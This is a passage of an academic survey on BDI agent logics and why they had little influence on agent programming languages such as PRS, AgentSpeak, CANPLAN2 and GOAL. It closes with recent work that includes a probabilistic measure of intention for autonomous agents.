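6. Drop the goals and intentions that the agent has achieved, and those that have become impossible.

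They considered this interpreter faithful to the theory but unusable. It requires beliefs, desires and intentions that are closed under logical consequence, and no algorithm can carry out all the proofs this involves. In PRS they therefore simplified each attitude:

- *Beliefs* concern only the present and contain no "or" and no "if … then". The courier robot can store *leftopen*, but it cannot store *leftopen* ∨ *rightopen*, which is all it knows before it has looked.
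- *Options* take the form of plans that a programmer has written, much like those in AgentSpeak.
- *Intentions* are stacks of plans, much like the stack of unfinished procedures in an ordinary program.

Their program for Sydney airport shows how much this changes. In the theory, an aircraft's agent has one belief world for each possible wind speed at a point on its route, with a branch for each speed and altitude the aircraft could fly at. Its goal worlds contain only the branches that arrive on time, and its intention worlds contain only the best of those, such as the ones that use the least fuel. In the program, the agent's plans contain only the most fuel-efficient trajectories, so the programmer has already made the choice that the intention relation was supposed to represent.

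### Worlds that no program contains

One explanation for the gap is that nothing in a program like PRS corresponds to an accessibility relation. On the panel, Georgeff described a belief as any representation of the state of the world, even the value of a variable, and said that intentions may simply be a set of executing threads that the system can interrupt. He still thought beliefs should conform to a logic of belief. But a designer cannot check whether they do without a rule for working out which worlds the agent considers possible from the state of the program.

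If the lack of such a rule is an obstacle, logics that have one should be easier to apply. The logic of knowledge has one, and it is easier to apply. In this logic, the courier knows p if the data in its memory and sensors rule out p being false. The model checker MCMAS uses this definition. In 2000 Michael Wooldridge called theories of this kind *computationally grounded*.

Desire and intention are harder to ground in this way, because an agent's data do not determine which worlds it wants. In 2004 Rafael Bordini and Álvaro Moreira instead defined the attitudes of an AgentSpeak agent directly from the state of its program. The agent believes what is in its belief base and intends the goals in its current stacks of plans. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) extends AgentSpeak's formal semantics to messages, which Rao's original language did not cover.

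This makes it possible to verify claims about an agent's intentions. It also removes the side-effect problem, since a courier intends to drain its battery only if that goal appears in one of its stacks. But Bordini and Moreira achieve this by giving up possible worlds, so their success supports the explanation and is only weak evidence that the older logics were useful.

### The cost of reasoning

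Agents do not prove theorems while they run because, as Rao and Georgeff point out, a proof can take an unbounded amount of time, during which the agent does nothing. For the same reason, Rao and Georgeff rejected using Concurrent MetateM, Michael Fisher's language for executing temporal formulas directly, in environments that change about as fast as the agent calculates.

Slow reasoning is a weaker explanation for why designers rarely used the logics before an agent started running, when they had plenty of time. Rao and Georgeff saw a place for theorem provers at that stage. If the main obstacles had been incomplete axioms and slow reasoning, the complete axioms and decision procedures of 1998 should have brought designers back to the logics. Herzig and colleagues found no such revival 19 years later.

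ATL provides another test, because its model checking takes only polynomial time. It gained several tools and applications, including Léveillé's plan generator, which does all its reasoning before the agents start. Efficient model checking seems to help a logic become a tool for analysis, but it has not led to agents that reason in ATL as they act.

The test is imperfect for two reasons. Checking ATL formulas takes little computation only if agents have full information and someone has listed every state. ATL also has no operators for belief, desire or intention, so builders of BDI agents may have ignored it because it did not describe what they were building. Jamroga, van der Hoek and Wooldridge added intentions to ATL, but the main ATL tools and applications do not include them.

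### Perfect reasoners and competing axioms

The logics describe agents that believe every logical truth, and this idealisation mattered to builders mainly because it made the faithful interpreter need too much computation to run. If builders had objected to the idealisation itself, logics that avoid it, or at least avoid it for intentions, should have been more popular with them, but there is little sign that they were. The logic of knowledge also describes perfect reasoners, yet it is one of the logics with working tools, because designers can read it as describing what information an agent has. In their own programs, builders easily avoided logical perfection by storing simple facts and drawing few conclusions from them.

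The lack of an agreed logic of intention could also have discouraged builders from relying on any one logic, but they did not agree on a programming language either. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) lists seven BDI-style languages, including AgentSpeak, Jason, Jadex and GOAL, and says there are many more. Agreement was also not enough for success, since programmers could still ignore the single semantics that FIPA settled on for messages.

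Disagreement among researchers may still have had some effect. They largely agreed on single-minded commitment, the rule that an agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has succeeded or that success is no longer possible. This is one of the few parts of the theory that designers of agent languages deliberately tried to implement.

### Missing algorithms

Pollack's explanation fits the record best. She listed several tasks for which an agent with Bratman-style plans needs algorithms. It must weigh new options in the context of its existing plans, a problem she was working on with John Horty. It must find means to its ends while taking those plans into account. It must also decide when to add detail to a partial plan, a question that to her knowledge nobody had investigated.

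A BDI logic can require an agent to stay committed, but it provides no method for any of these tasks. Even in Rao and Georgeff's interpreter, "generate options" and "deliberate" are names for procedures that somebody else has to write. The questions put to the panel included a comparison with logic programming, where programs run by a definite proof procedure that had no equivalent for BDI agents.

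If this explanation is right, a theory should have more influence when it comes with a procedure. The theory of joint commitments can be turned into a rule about when to report news to the team, and it shaped the teamwork systems GRATE* and STEAM. ATL's algorithm produces strategies as well as checking whether a formula holds, which is why Léveillé could use it to generate plans. FIPA's definitions gave programmers no procedure to run. These are only a few cases, and researchers rather than companies built most of the systems, but all of the cases fit the explanation.

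### Decision theory and learning

Builders also had alternatives. By 1999, utility-maximizing agents had proved particularly successful for understanding how agents interact. The panel's organizers also observed that the basic BDI model seemed unsuited to systems that must learn.

Competition from these approaches cannot explain the original gap, which had appeared by 1995 among people who were building BDI agents. If competition had been the main cause, BDI logics and BDI programs should have declined together. The panelists did not think builders had to choose between BDI and the other approaches. Pollack suggested that an agent could use economic methods to weigh the options its plans leave open. Tambe matched BDI concepts to Soar, where an intention is a selected operator and a commitment strategy is a condition for terminating that operator.

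Learning helps explain why the logics have little influence on more recent agents. A policy trained by trial and error need not contain any explicit goals or plans for the axioms to apply to.

### When a plan fails

The difference between theory and practice is easiest to see when a plan fails. Sardina and Padgham (2007), in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, compare single-minded commitment with AgentSpeak, which allows an agent to drop a whole intention as soon as it cannot take the next step. In their example, a thirsty agent goes to a shop to buy a can of soda and finds that the cans have sold out. An AgentSpeak agent may then give up on quenching its thirst, even though the shop has bottled water.

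AgentSpeak is less persistent here than many implemented BDI systems, which try another plan when one fails. An earlier language, CANPLAN, can be too persistent. Its agents may keep the subgoal of buying soda until they achieve it or a special failure condition becomes true, so they may wait indefinitely for a delivery.

Sardina and Padgham's language, CANPLAN2, allows an agent to abandon a blocked plan only if it has another plan it can act on. A goal has the form Goal(s, P, f), where s is the state to achieve, P is the program for achieving it, and f is a condition for giving up. If P finishes and s is still false, the agent starts P again. This resembles Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal relative to a reason, since f can be that the goal is impossible or no longer needed. But the programmer has to write f, whereas Cohen and Levesque's agent may drop a goal whenever it comes to believe,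 for whatever reason, that the goal is impossible.

The table compares three couriers that intend to deliver a parcel through the left corridor.

| What happens | Single-minded commitment | AgentSpeak | CANPLAN2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corridor is closed for an hour, and the courier has no other plan. | It keeps the intention to deliver. | It may drop the delivery. | It waits. |
| The corridor is closed for an hour, and the courier has a plan for the right one. | It keeps the intention to deliver. | It may drop the delivery. | It switches to the right corridor. |
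| Another robot delivers the parcel, and the courier notices. | It is free to drop the intention. | It carries on with its plan if it can. | It drops the goal. |

The AgentSpeak courier carries on in the last row because its goal is a task to perform rather than a state to reach. De Silva and colleagues explain that an agent generally does not drop such a goal when its beliefs change. A programmer can add the missing checks by hand, and Jomi Hübner and others published patterns for doing so in Jason, an interpreter for AgentSpeak.

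The soda example is also a problem for Rao and Georgeff's logic. If our courier is single-minded about using the left corridor, it must keep that intention while the corridor is closed, even if the right corridor is open, because it believes the left one will reopen. Their logic does not record that one intention serves another, so it cannot express the rule that the courier should give up a means when a better one is available. CANPLAN2 gets this information from the order in which goals give rise to subgoals. Sardina and Padgham thus took a principle from the theory and, by working on the program, found what the principle lacked.

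### GOAL and the logic of intention

The strongest evidence against the claim is GOAL, a programming language directly shaped by a modal theory of agents. A GOAL agent's goals are states it tries to reach. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues describe the commitment strategy as one of the main insights of agent logics and use it to define how GOAL programs run. They also provide a logic for proving properties of these programs and use it to prove an example program correct.

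Hindriks and van der Hoek (2008), in *GOAL Agents Instantiate Intention Logic*, proved that the logic for verifying GOAL programs can be embedded in Cohen and Levesque's logic. An embedding translates every formula of one logic into a formula of the other and preserves validity. Designers can therefore use a fragment of Cohen and Levesque's logic to prove facts about GOAL agents. Hindriks and van der Hoek conclude that the gap between agent logics and agent programs is smaller than people commonly believe.

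The proof translates statements about GOAL agents into Cohen and Levesque's logic, but many formulas of that logic have no counterpart in GOAL. As Meyer and colleagues noted, GOAL cannot express persistence, so the two correspond much more closely on belief and goals than on commitment and intention.

GOAL is also a favourable case because, as Hindriks explains in *A verification logic for goal agents*, he and his colleagues originally designed the language to connect agent programming to agent theory. The embedding shows that such a connection is possible, but not that AgentSpeak or PRS has one.

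Hindriks and van der Hoek did put the connection to practical use by extending GOAL with goals about time. For a courier, such a goal might be to deliver a parcel and keep the door closed until then. In 2020 de Silva and colleagues found that most agent languages still supported such goals only in a few special cases.

### Research in 2025 and 2026

The words "belief", "desire" and "intention" have spread much further than the logics. By 2013 the BDI model was the predominant view of rational agency among people who verified agent programs, and many programming languages used its terms. But a programmer can learn these terms from Bratman or from PRS, so their popularity is weak evidence that the logics had any influence.

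Some recent work on BDI agents continues the programming tradition. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) cites languages and platforms including AgentSpeak, Jadex, JACK and AgentSpeak(ER), a 2018 extension of AgentSpeak. In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025) turn the BDI vocabulary into an ontology, a structured set of concepts that different programs can share. They designed it to answer 18 questions, such as which beliefs led to a desire and when an intention was in force, and tested it with language models and on a platform for rule-based agents. They mention possible worlds as background, but the ontology represents mental states as objects with properties and dates. Léveillé's plan generator, by contrast, depends on ATL to find plans.

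The clearest case of citing the logics without using them is *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis about responsibility for harm. Cano Córdoba asks whether an autonomous car that hits a pedestrian was acting intentionally. One could look up a BDI agent's intentions, but a policy produced by machine learning has no explicit intentions. The thesis therefore models the situation as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to new states with fixed probabilities. It builds on *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023).

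For a possible goal and a state s, let P_max and P_min be the probabilities of reaching the goal under the best and the worst policy for reaching it, and let P_agent be the probability under the agent's own policy. Two quantities then measure the evidence for intention:

- *Agency:* P_max − P_min. This is how much the agent can influence the result from s.
- *Intention quotient:* (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min). This is how close the agent comes to doing all it can to reach the goal.

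Suppose the courier at the fork could deliver the parcel with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and its policy succeeds with probability 0.7. Its agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and its intention quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.75. In the hall the range is 0.3 to 0.5 and its policy succeeds with probability 0.35, so its agency is 0.2 and its quotient is 0.25. Cano Córdoba averages the quotients over several states, weighted by agency, which gives (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.65. The fork counts for more because the courier's choice matters more there. If the result is inconclusive, Cano Córdoba generates similar situations and examines what the agent would have done in them.

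The thesis cites Cohen and Levesque and defines commitment similarly. After some moment in a sequence of events, the agent's quotient must stay high unless the goal has become nearly impossible or nearly certain. These exceptions are probabilistic versions of the two grounds on which an agent may drop a persistent goal. But the definition allows the starting moment to be the last in the sequence. If the sequence ends with the goal achieved, the goal is certain at that point and the condition holds trivially. A car that hits a pedestrian would then count as committed to doing so, however hard it had tried to brake. Requiring commitment to begin some time before the end would avoid this.

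The side-effect problem also returns. If the alternative is staying at home, a dental patient who has a tooth filled makes pain as likely as she can, so her intention quotient for pain is 1. Cano Córdoba lets the investigator restrict which policies are compared. If every policy compared gets the tooth filled, and every filling hurts, then P_max and P_min for pain are equal. Her agency is 0, and there is no evidence that she intended the pain. The result therefore depends on which alternatives the investigator considers relevant, much as intention in Khaitovich and Özgün's logic depends on which sentences are relevant to the agent's problem.
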